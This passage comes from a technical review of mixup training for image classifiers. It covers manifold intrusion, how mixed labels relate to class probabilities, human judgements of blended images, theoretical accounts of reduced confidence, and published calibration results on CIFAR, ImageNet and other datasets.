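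They trained a ResNet-18 with mixup on the digit images of MNIST and on both CIFAR datasets. Even at α = 1024, where almost every training input is an even blend, accuracy on the original training images came within 1% of ordinary training. This is surprising because an epoch of mixup (one pass through as many pairs as there are images) contains on average only one unmixed image. A further theorem partly explains the result. Given six or more examples drawn from a continuous distribution, the midpoints of all pairs almost surely determine the original examples. The blends therefore contain enough information in principle to recover the originals, but the theorem does not explain why a network extracts it so quickly.

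Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether the condition holds for images by measuring how close mixtures came to training images of a third class. The smallest distances they found were 11.4 for MNIST, 17.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.9 for CIFAR-100. A network with steep enough slopes can fit both labels at such distances, and they conclude that conflicts with real examples do not explain the poor results that Guo, Mao and Zhang reported at high α. The check is approximate because it used a fifth of each dataset and left out mixtures that fall near another example of one of the two mixed classes, which the condition also rules out. Pixel distance is also an unreliable measure of visual similarity, so a mixture can look like an "8" without being near any particular "8".

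Intrusion is easier to find in data with few dimensions. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) took 38 public datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features, and removed every mixture whose nearest real example belonged to neither of the mixed classes. Accuracy rose by more than 1% on 24 datasets and changed by less than that on the other 14. On one synthetic dataset, in which each of two classes forms two circles, mixup was about 34 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training.

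Manifold intrusion may also occur in text. *inversedMixup* (2026) turned mixed sentence representations back into readable sentences and asked a language model whether the mixed labels fit 100 of them. It found intrusion and linked more even mixing to a higher risk of it. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) notes that mixtures can conflict with each other as well as with real examples, and proposes limiting mixing to nearby pairs.

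### From mixing weight to probability

A mixture's label is questionable even when the mixture isn't close to any real example. The label comes from the mixing weight λ, which describes how the input was made and may not match how often inputs like it belong to a class, as a calibrated probability would.

They can differ in either direction. Suppose the inputs of class A follow a bell curve around 0, those of class B follow one around 1, and both classes are equally common. With a standard deviation of σ, the true probability of B at position $x$ is

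$$P(B\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)/\sigma^2}}.$$

A mixture of 70% of an example at 0 and 30% of an example at 1 is at 0.3, and its label gives B a probability of 0.3. If σ is 0.25, the true probability is 0.04, so the label is far too uncertain. If σ is 1, the classes overlap heavily and the true probability is 0.45, so the label is too certain. The label is the same in both cases because the mixing weight doesn't depend on how widely the classes spread.

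Liu and colleagues treat the difference as label noise. They show that the chance of a wrong label is at least the total variation distance between the mixed label and the true class probabilities. With two classes, this distance is the difference between the mixed and true probabilities of either class, which is 0.26 in the bell-curve example with σ = 0.25. The distance is zero for every mixture only if the true probabilities change linearly between examples, which is rare where classes are well separated.

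Sohn and colleagues tested whether an S-shaped label, like the curve in the formula, works better than a linear one. They trained logistic regression on 160 small datasets after removing intruding mixtures. The S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy than the linear ones on 87 datasets, the same on 23 and lower on 50. So the linear rule is not generally the best, and no single curve is best on every dataset.

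The question is harder for photographs, because blended photographs rarely occur outside training. Guo, Mao and Zhang define the correct label only on the data manifold, which is roughly the set of realistic images. By that definition, a double exposure of a cat and a dog has no true class, so a label of 0.7 has no class frequency to match.

### What people see in mixed images

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) examined whether mixed labels agree with human judgement in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*. They recruited 159 people to judge mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs in three studies.

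In the first study, 70 participants saw 249 pairs of images, each blended at eleven weights. They chose the blend they thought 100 other people would see as an even mixture of the two classes. On average they chose a blend close to the true midpoint, but for 101 of the pairs at least one version of the task produced an answer off by 0.15 or more.

In the second study, 81 participants looked at 2,070 mixtures with weights of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. They knew which two classes each image contained and estimated the mixing weight. The typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, as is usual when people sort gradual changes into categories. Estimates for individual images deviated much more from the true weights. For example, one even blend of a bird and a cat was judged 99% bird on average. Participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 0.79 for mixtures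 at 0.1 or 0.9, 0.72 for those at 0.25 or 0.75, and 0.63 for those at 0.5.

This task favors mixup because it limits the answer to the two classes in the blend. In the third study, eight participants labelled 100 mixtures freely, and on average 38.3% of the probability in their labels went to classes that were not in the mixture. This figure is rough because only two people saw each image, CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and often unclear, and the rule for converting answers into labels gave some probability to classes that participants had not ruled out. People may also fail to notice that an image is a blend. *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who are briefly shown a mixture of two images tend to perceive only one of them, and that neural networks tend to do the same.

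Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary images plus the 2,070 mixtures, and varied only the labels of the mixtures. They compared the networks' probabilities on 3,000 unmixed test images with labels collected from many people:

| Labels of the mixtures | Cross-entropy against human labels | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No mixtures added | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Random labels | 2.11 | 0.24 |
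| Equal probability for all classes | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| Mixed labels | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| Weights estimated by people | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| Estimated weights, smoothed according to people's uncertainty | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Labels closer to human perception did slightly worse than ordinary mixed labels, though the margins of error overlap. Adding people's uncertainty gave the best results in both columns. But the gain may come from smoothing, since this version spreads probability over all ten classes and the comparison includes no equally smoothed mixed labels made without human input.

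The random labels contain no information about the images, yet training on them lowered the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.24, almost as much as training on the mixed labels did. It also made the cross-entropy worse. Training on softer labels can lower confidence on every input, so a fall in calibration error after mixup is weak evidence that the network has learned which inputs are ambiguous.

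### Whether the labels need to be true

Guo, Mao and Zhang themselves defend mixup by arguing that a label may be useful in training without being true. A large network can fit its training examples with many different functions, most of which do poorly on new inputs. Requiring the output to be roughly linear between examples rules out many of these. As long as no mixture intrudes, the network can still classify every training example correctly, and where an input has no true label, there is nothing for the mixed label to contradict.

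The accuracy results support this reply. Besides the mismatched weights described earlier, Zou and colleagues tried labels that ran in the wrong direction, giving an image's class 60% when the mixture contained 90% of that image, and 90% when it contained 60%. The networks still did better than with ordinary training. Collins and colleagues also ran full mixup with S-shaped label curves fitted to people's estimates for each pair of classes. The calibration error was 0.10 with either kind of label, and the cross-entropy was 1.16 with the fitted curves and 1.15 with the linear rule.

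A network can fit such labels too closely. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs. Test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs with mixup, but not with ordinary training. They explain this with a simpler regression model, in which gradient descent first learns the pattern that the mixed labels share with the true ones and only later fits the errors. The decline came much later when they also cropped and flipped the images at random, as most practitioners do, so normal training runs may never reach it.

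Accuracy depends only on which class has the largest probability. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if a point is nearer to class A on every mixing line that passes through it, the classifier that minimizes the mixup loss assigns it to A. This can put the boundary as far as halfway to the next class. On two interlocking crescents of points, an ordinary network learned an almost straight boundary, while networks trained with mixup learned boundaries that followed the curves. To produce such a boundary, the label on A's side of the midpoint only has to favor A, whether it gives A a probability of 0.6 or 0.95.

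Calibration depends on the value of the mixed label and on whether the ambiguous inputs a classifier meets in use resemble the mixtures. A handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7 is usually a single stroke with a short bar, which looks nothing like a faint 1 on top of a faint 7. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that confidence learned from such unrealistic pixel blends carries over poorly to real images. They generated realistic in-between images instead, but the mixing ratio still did not reliably match the class probability, so they had to estimate new labels.

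## Why mixing lowers confidence on ordinary inputs

In practice, mixup lowers a classifier's confidence on the whole photographs it receives in use, as well as on mixtures. This happens even though a network that fitted the mixed labels exactly would still be fully confident on its original training images. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls rapidly as the mixing strength α grows, until the model is underconfident.

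The simplest reason is that a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so the labels of nearby mixtures affect its output on unmixed images. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) derives the combined effect of these labels.

### Shrunken images and shrunken labels

The mixup loss is an average over pairs of examples. Carratino and colleagues rewrite it as an average over single examples by assigning each mixture to whichever of its two examples has the larger share. Call that share θ. It lies between one half and 1, and its average $\bar\theta$ is 0.75 at α = 1. For a given example $i$, the average over all partners and all values of θ is

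$$x'_i = \bar{x} + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad y'_i = \bar{y} + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar{y}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image and $\bar{y}$ the average label. Each actual mixture differs from this average by some noise in the image and some noise in the label, and both kinds of noise average out to zero. Mixup is thus the same as ordinary training on images and labels that have moved a quarter of the way towards their means, with noise added. This is an exact identity, not an approximation.

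For example, a pixel with brightness 200, where the average image has 120, moves to 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 180. With ten equally common classes, the average label is 0.1 for every class. The true class therefore gets 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775, and each other class gets 0.1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.025. Label smoothing with ε = 0.25 produces exactly these labels. Stronger mixing moves them further:

| Mixing strength α | Average larger share | Label of the true class | Label of each other class | Logit gap that fits these labels |
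|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.8 |

Carratino and colleagues prove that shrunken labels make a linear classifier less certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. If a classifier trained on the original labels has average entropy $H$ on the training examples, one trained on the shrunken labels has an average entropy of at least

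$$\bar\theta\,H + (1-\bar\theta)\,H(\bar{y}).$$

With ten equally common classes, $H(\bar{y})$ is log 10, or 2.30, so at α = 1 the average entropy is at least 0.58, even if the original classifier was almost certain about every input. A prediction with confidence 0.89 has about this entropy if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

This result covers only the labels, but mixup also shrinks the images toward their average, and the two effects can cancel. Carratino and colleagues show that they cancel completely in linear regression with squared error, so mixup doesn't change the fitted line. A classifier trained with cross-entropy is different, because it can match the shrunken labels with finite logits, whereas matching one-hot labels exactly would require infinite ones.

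For a classifier, the label of 0.775 applies to the shrunken image, and an ordinary test image has a third more contrast. If the network's logits grew in proportion to an image's distance from the average image, the logit gap of 3.4 would become 4.6 on the ordinary image, and the confidence would be 0.92. The labels alone would then lower confidence by less than 0.775 suggests.

### What the noise penalizes

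The noise in the image and the noise in the label come from the same partner, so they are linked. If the partner is a dog, the image contains some dog and the label gives "dog" some probability. Carratino and colleagues approximate the effect of this noise by a second-order Taylor expansion, which turns it into extra terms in the loss. With two classes, let $f$ be the logit, $p$ the probability it gives, and $v = p(1-p)$. The extra loss at each shrunken example is then

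$$\tfrac12\, v\,\nabla f^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}\nabla f \;-\; \Sigma_{xy}^{\top}\nabla f \;+\; \tfrac12\,(p - y')\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_{xx}\nabla^2 f\bigr),$$

where $\nabla f$ holds the slopes of the logit, $\nabla^2 f$ its curvature, $\Sigma_{xx}$ the covariance of the image noise, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between image noise and label noise.

The first term penalizes a logit that changes steeply along the directions in which training images differ, so on its own it would be lowest for a flat function. The second term rewards a slope wherever a change in the image goes with a change in the label. Their sum is lowest when the predicted probability changes as fast as it would in a linear fit of the labels to the images. The last term penalizes certain kinds of curvature, but only where the prediction differs from the shrunken label.

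The shrunken labels and the noise strengthen each other, because the labels keep the network in a range where the penalty on steep slopes has an effect. The factor $v$ is close to zero when the network is very confident. At a probability of 0.999, $v$ is only 0.001, so the penalty would hardly affect the network. With α = 1, the shrunken label in a two-class problem is 0.875, where $v$ is 0.109, about a hundred times larger.

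Carratino and colleagues suggest that the link between the two kinds of noise may also explain why mixup does worse when images and labels get independent weights. Zou and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their version still mixed the labels of the same two examples used to make the image, which keeps much of the link in place.

A Taylor expansion is accurate for small noise, but mixup can add up to half of another photograph. To check the approximation, Carratino and colleagues trained the small network LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the extra terms instead of mixtures, leaving out the curvature term because it made training unstable. Loss and accuracy developed much as they do with real mixup, and confidence on test images was similarly low. Ordinary training made LeNet very confident, and label smoothing gave confidence in between. This ordering suggests that the noise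 lowers confidence beyond what the labels do, although the ordering also depends on the strength of the smoothing.

### Undoing the shrinkage when predicting

If a network has learned to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, it makes sense to give it shrunken images in use and then to stretch its output back. Carratino and colleagues propose the corrected prediction

$$\bar{y}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{\bar\theta}\Bigr) + \frac{1}{\bar\theta}\,f\bigl(\bar\theta x + (1-\bar\theta)\bar{x}\bigr),$$

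where $f$ now stands for all the logits. When all classes are equally common, the first part adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax ignores it. What remains is a division of the logits by $\bar\theta$, which is temperature scaling with a preset temperature of 0.75 at α = 1, or 0.82 at α = 0.5, and so raises confidence. The rule needs no held-out data, because α alone determines the temperature.

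Unlike temperature scaling, the rule can change the predicted class, because the network also receives a fainter image. The rule has no effect if the average image is zero and the logits are proportional to the input, because the fainter image lowers the logits by the same factor that the division restores. The rule also doesn't fully reverse the label shrinkage, because it stretches logits rather than probabilities. Logits that fit the label of 0.775 give a probability of 0.92 after the division, whereas a full reversal would give 1.

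On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule generally improved the accuracy, loss and expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-34 trained with mixup. It made networks trained without mixup worse, as one would expect if it corrects something specific to mixup. Carratino and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with mixup on ImageNet and tested it on several sets of images:

| Test images | ECE at α = 0.25, plain | ECE at α = 0.25, corrected | ECE at α = 0.5, plain | ECE at α = 0.5, corrected |
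|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| ImageNetV2 (a newly collected test set) | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 0.363 | 0.432 | 0.316 | 0.432 |

At α = 0.5, the rule cut the ECE on ordinary ImageNet images from 0.071 to 0.028 and the cross-entropy from 0.948 to 0.885, while accuracy barely changed (77.7% to 77.8%). At α = 0.25, plain mixup was already well calibrated, and the rule made the ECE slightly worse, though within the margin of error.

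The rule raised the ECE on every other test set in the table. The reason is clearest on ImageNet-A, where the network is right only about 2% of the time, so nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence. At α = 0.5, the rule must have raised its average confidence from about 34% to about 45%. Plain mixup at this strength is probably underconfident on ordinary test images, and the same low confidence makes it less overconfident on harder ones. On corrupted CIFAR images, plain mixup's advantage over the corrected version grew as the corruption became more severe.

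Mixup's low confidence helps on difficult images, but the amount by which it lowers confidence, like a preset temperature, can suit only one level of difficulty. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which the mixup settings that make a network most robust to corrupted images can leave it much worse calibrated.

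### Two Gaussian classes

Carratino and colleagues explain why confidence falls but not when the fall improves calibration. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from the one that introduced mixup, answers this for a model simple enough to solve. Two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common. Within each class, the $d$ input coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean input is $\mu$ when $y = 1$ and $-\mu$ when $y = -1$, so the true logit of class 1 is $2\mu^{\top}x$.

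The classifier doesn't know μ and estimates it from $n$ examples as

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,$$

so its logit is $2w^{\top}x$. It has $d$ parameters, one for each coordinate. Random error in the estimate makes $w$ too long, adding about $d/n$ to its squared length. Zhang and colleagues show that the logit should really be smaller by the factor

$$r = \frac{w^{\top}\mu}{\lVert w\rVert^2} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d/n}.$$

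When there are many examples per parameter, $r$ is close to 1 and the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. If there are only as many examples as parameters and μ has length 1, $r$ is one half, so the classifier's logits are twice as large as they should be.

Mixup replaces each product $y_i x_i$ in the estimate with the product of a mixed input and a mixed label. Averaging over all pairs gives

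$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\bigr)\bigl(\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j\bigr) = \bigl[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\bigr]\,w + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}.$$

If the training set has equally many examples of each class, the average label $\bar{y}$ is zero and the last term disappears. Mixing then multiplies the weights by the average of $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, which for the Beta(α, α) distribution is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$. For uniform λ this factor is 2/3, so a logit of 3 becomes 2 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.88.

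Whether this is an improvement depends on how far the logit should have fallen. With μ of length 1, the cases compare as follows for an input where the ordinary classifier has a logit of 3:

| Parameters per example, d/n | Correct logit | Correct confidence | Confidence without mixup | Confidence with mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
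| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the theorems, this pattern holds for large $d$ and $n$. When $d$ and $n$ are comparable in size, some choice of mixing distribution lowers the ECE with high probability, but when $d/n$ tends to zero, any fixed amount of mixing raises it. If the classes are far enough apart, a small amount of mixing lowers the ECE more as $d/n$ grows. Zhang and colleagues prove the same results for the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any level of confidence.

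The result also holds for inputs that an unknown function produces from Gaussian data, provided that the classifier can use a learned function that nearly reverses the unknown one. This allows data of almost any shape, but it assumes that the hardest part of the learning, finding that reverse function, has already succeeded.

Another theorem concerns distribution shift. If the class centers move from $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in training to $\mu'$ and $-\mu'$ in use, mixup still lowers the ECE as long as $(\mu'-\mu)^{\top}\mu \le d/(2n)$. This condition restricts the shift in only one direction, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a limit on the shift's size. A shift that moves the classes closer together always meets the condition, however large it is. The theorem excludes shifts that make the classes much easier to tell apart, since lower confidence would then be a mistake.

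Zhang and colleagues also study pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels. In the Gaussian model, this can improve or worsen calibration, and adding mixup to the final training stage lowers the ECE for a suitable mixing distribution. With an 18-layer ResNet that had labels for half of its training images, pseudo-labels alone lowered the ECE in two of the four cases they show and raised it in the other two. Adding mixup improved calibration both where pseudo-labels had lowered the ECE and where they had raised it.

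### What one temperature would do

Multiplying every logit by 2/3 is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.5. In the Gaussian model with balanced labels, a single temperature can therefore reproduce the entire effect of mixup.

A fitted temperature would do better than mixup. The correct logit is $r$ times the classifier's logit for every input, so a temperature of $1/r$ removes the calibration error, whatever the number of parameters. Mixup can't lower a logit by more than half in this model, because the factor $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$ is never below one half. With four parameters per example, even the strongest mixing only lowers the logit of 3 to 1.5, when it should be 0.6.

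The theorems compare mixup with a classifier that nobody has recalibrated. This comparison is relevant when labelled data are too scarce to hold any out, a case in which Zhang and colleagues recommend mixup. It doesn't show whether mixup does more for deep networks than lower their confidence. Mixup could in principle reduce a deep network's confidence more on ambiguous images than on clear ones, which no single temperature does. The Gaussian model can't show this effect, because mixing rescales all its logits equally. The model also estimates its weights by simple averaging, so it doesn't describe a network that fits mixed labels by minimizing cross-entropy.

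*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that when classes overlap, temperature scaling can fail to calibrate an ordinarily trained model, while training with a modified form of mixup can give reasonably good calibration. However, *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) observes that mixup can leave a network worse calibrated than ordinary training after temperature scaling is applied to both. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms this in its experiments and notes that there is still no theory of standard mixup combined with temperature scaling.

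### Larger and smaller networks

To test whether the pattern holds for neural networks, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with mixup at α = 1 and without it. In one series, they used eight hidden layers and varied the width from 10 to 3,000 neurons per layer. In another, they varied the number of hidden layers from 1 to 24 and fixed the width at 400 neurons with random cropping and flipping, or 80 without. In every experiment, mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks, but it sometimes raised the ECE of the smaller ones. It also tended to lower the test loss of the larger networks.

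Zhang and colleagues see this as matching their theory. The effect is in the direction they predict, but the number of parameters per example doesn't carry over directly. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so even the network with 10 neurons per layer has more than 30,000 weights in its first layer, for 50,000 training images. That ratio isn't small, and in the Gaussian model with μ of length 1 it would be close to the ratio where mixup works best.

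Overconfidence explains the results more simply. Larger networks of this kind tend to be more overconfident, so lowering their confidence improves calibration, while a small network with little excess confidence becomes underconfident. The experiments can't show whether temperature scaling would have done as well, because none of them used it.

### Features in the last layer

We can also observe the effect directly in deep networks. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of numbers called features, with separate weights for each class. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern that appears late in ordinary training, which they named neural collapse. The features of all training examples in a class converge to nearly the same point. The points for different classes end up equally far from the center and at equal angles to each other, and each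 class's weights point in the same direction as its features. With three classes, the points form the corners of an equilateral triangle.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) studied how mixup changes this arrangement. They trained a wide ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and plotted the features of mixtures from three classes at a time. Mixtures of two examples from the same class gathered at the corners. Mixtures from different classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between the classes, with the most even mixtures in the middle. In networks trained without mixup, mixtures of both kinds lay loosely around the corners, and many of the even ones were scattered between them.

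The mixtures between the corners became denser as λ approached one half, and in some plots they were sparse near the corners. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the features were simple averages of those at the corners.

Mixtures crowd near the decision boundary because of how logits relate to probabilities. For the classifier's prediction to match the label of a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ, the logits of the two classes must differ by log(λ/(1 − λ)). This gap is 0.85 for λ = 0.7, 2.2 for λ = 0.9 and 4.6 for λ = 0.99. If unmixed examples have a gap of 10, a mixture that is 90% cat lies less than a quarter of the way from the boundary to the unmixed cat examples. At α = 1, 80% of mixtures have λ between 0.1 and 0.9, so they lie at least this close to the boundary.

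Fisher and colleagues also derive the best features in a simplified model. They let the features take any value, add a penalty on their size, and assume that the class weights already have the equal-angle arrangement. The best features for same-class mixtures then lie in the direction of that class's weights, whatever λ is. For mixtures of different classes, the best features are combinations of the two classes' weights that change with λ. The predicted channels form a hexagon, while the real ones on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST had a more elongated shape. When Fisher and colleagues fixed the weights in the ideal arrangement from the start, the channels came closer to the prediction, and the network was still 97.35% accurate.

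In this model, an unmixed training image has a one-hot label, so it belongs at a corner, where confidence is highest. Fisher and colleagues expect some ordinary test images to get lower confidence because their features are noisy versions of those of training mixtures. An image whose features fall in a channel gets low confidence, and a little noise can also push it across the boundary into the wrong class. Confidence and accuracy would then fall together, as calibration requires. Fisher and colleagues do not measure how many test images end up in the channels.

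Their calibration results on CIFAR-10 differ sharply between the two networks:

| Network | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup, α = 0.4 | ECE with mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Vision transformer | 0.122 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Without mixup, the vision transformer misclassified 13.1% of test images and had an ECE of 0.122, which means its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every image. Mixup at either strength removed most of this calibration error. The wide ResNet was much better calibrated without mixup. Mixup at α = 0.4 roughly halved its ECE, but at α = 1 the ECE was three times as high as without mixup.

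Underconfidence must explain at least part of that increase. With mixup at α = 1, the wide ResNet classified 97.3% of test images correctly, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.027 to its ECE. Underconfidence must have contributed at least 0.05, so the network's average confidence was at most 95%.

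## Calibration straight after training

In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, mixup improved or worsened calibration, depending on the network and on α. Measurements on many more networks and datasets help show when each outcome is likely. Unless noted otherwise, these measurements are of models straight after training, without temperature scaling.

### The first measurements

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks on four sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and STL-10). They compared mixup with ordinary training and with two other methods that discourage high confidence, label smoothing and a penalty on low-entropy outputs. Mixup generally had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). It also lowered the ECE of a small network on three text datasets. Sentences can't be averaged like pixels, so for text they mixed the embeddings,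 the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

They give exact figures for a ResNet-18:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
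| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

With weak mixing, the gains in calibration are small. On CIFAR-10 the ECE fell by 0.004, while chance alone can shift an error rate of 5% by about 0.002. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 0.014. However, another table in the same paper gives an ECE of 0.047 for what appears to be the same mixup network, with the same accuracy of 79.57%, and that figure would leave almost no gain.

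The harm at α = 1 is much larger. The ECE more than quadrupled on CIFAR-10 and nearly doubled on CIFAR-100, while accuracy was about the same as with weaker mixing. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified only 4% of the test images, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of the ECE of 0.100, and underconfidence must be the main cause. The original mixup paper used α = 1 for both CIFAR datasets, so anyone who copied that setting for its accuracy could end up with worse calibration than ordinary training gives.

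### How the error depends on mixing strength

When Thulasidasan and colleagues varied α, they found the lowest ECE between 0.2 and 0.4. With very small values the network behaves as it does after ordinary training and is overconfident, and with large values it is underconfident. They also measured overconfidence separately, with an overconfidence error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

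$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr).$$

The classifier in the earlier example makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 65 are right. Only the 0.9 bin counts, because only there does confidence exceed accuracy, so the overconfidence error is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.045. Overconfidence error fell steadily as α increased. It isn't a way to detect too much mixing, because it is zero for any network that is underconfident in every bin, however low the network's confidence.

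Stronger mixing softens the labels even if no mixture coincides with a real example. This can explain the underconfidence at high α without manifold intrusion, which Thulasidasan and colleagues connect with it.

No single value of α suits every network. Fisher and colleagues' vision transformer was slightly better calibrated at α = 1 than at 0.4, while for Carratino and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet even 0.5 was too high.

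Thulasidasan and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet. Mixup gave better calibration than either of the methods that only soften labels or outputs on the larger network, ResNeXt-101, but not on ResNet-50. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) gives the ECE for ResNet-50 as 3.2% with mixup, 2.9% with the entropy penalty and 1.8% with label smoothing. Mixup was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods on both networks.

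### Mixed images with hard labels

Mixup's improvement in calibration depends on mixing the labels as well as the images. Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed the images as usual but gave each mixture the one-hot label of the nearer class. The networks still saw a much greater variety of images than in ordinary training, but the improvement in calibration disappeared on the datasets and networks they tried. They conclude that one-hot labels contribute to overconfidence.

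The amount of softening doesn't fully explain the effect on calibration. In the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.019 with mixup and 0.089 with label smoothing, even though mixup softened the labels more. Label smoothing left 0.90 of the probability on the true class, while mixup at α = 0.4 gives the heavier example's class about 0.86 on average, by Carratino and colleagues' calculation. A likely reason is that label smoothing softens the label of every image, while mixup softens it only when the image is a blend. At α = 0.4 many mixtures are almost pure and their labels are almost one-hot, so the network can learn to be confident about whole photographs.

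Longer training did not seem to bring the overconfidence back in mixup networks. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, five times as long as in their other experiments, and the ECE with mixup showed no upward trend. The training loss soon reached almost zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it, as it must when the labels are mixed. The accuracy of mixup networks may be less stable than their calibration, since Liu and colleagues saw accuracy fall during very long training without cropping and flipping.

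### Results in the opposite direction

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that mixup usually made calibration worse. They trained ResNets, wide ResNets and DenseNets of several sizes, with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), Birds (200 species) and Cars (196 models). For Birds and Cars they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The averages over all networks were:

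| Dataset | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.76% | 96.01% | 3.41% | 4.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 80.04% | 11.57% | 3.71% |
| SVHN | 96.32% | 96.41% | 1.90% | 5.00% |
| Birds | 78.51% | 79.63% | 2.39% | 14.22% |
| Cars | 86.74% | 86.67% | 2.06% | 18.13% |

The pattern is the same for the best network on each dataset. Mixup lowered ECE from 5.06% to 1.42% on CIFAR-100 but raised it on the other four datasets, for example from 0.50% to 4.91% on SVHN.

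The damage on Cars is clearly underconfidence. The networks misclassified 13.3% of the test images, so even full confidence in every prediction would have produced an ECE of only 13.3%, not the 18.1% measured. The damage also appears in the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which uses no bins. NLL rose from 0.52 to 0.71 on Cars, although accuracy was almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 1.08 to 0.79.

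As a remedy, Maroñas and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalizes the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy in each training batch. They treat accuracy as a constant, so the term affects the network only through its confidence. It reduced the average ECE of the mixup networks to 1.62% on CIFAR-10, 2.42% on CIFAR-100, 2.17% on SVHN, 4.95% on Birds and 2.84% on Cars. It made little difference to networks trained without mixup. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly, with confidence near 1, already incurs almost no penalty on those images while remaining overconfident on new ones.

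### Why the results disagree

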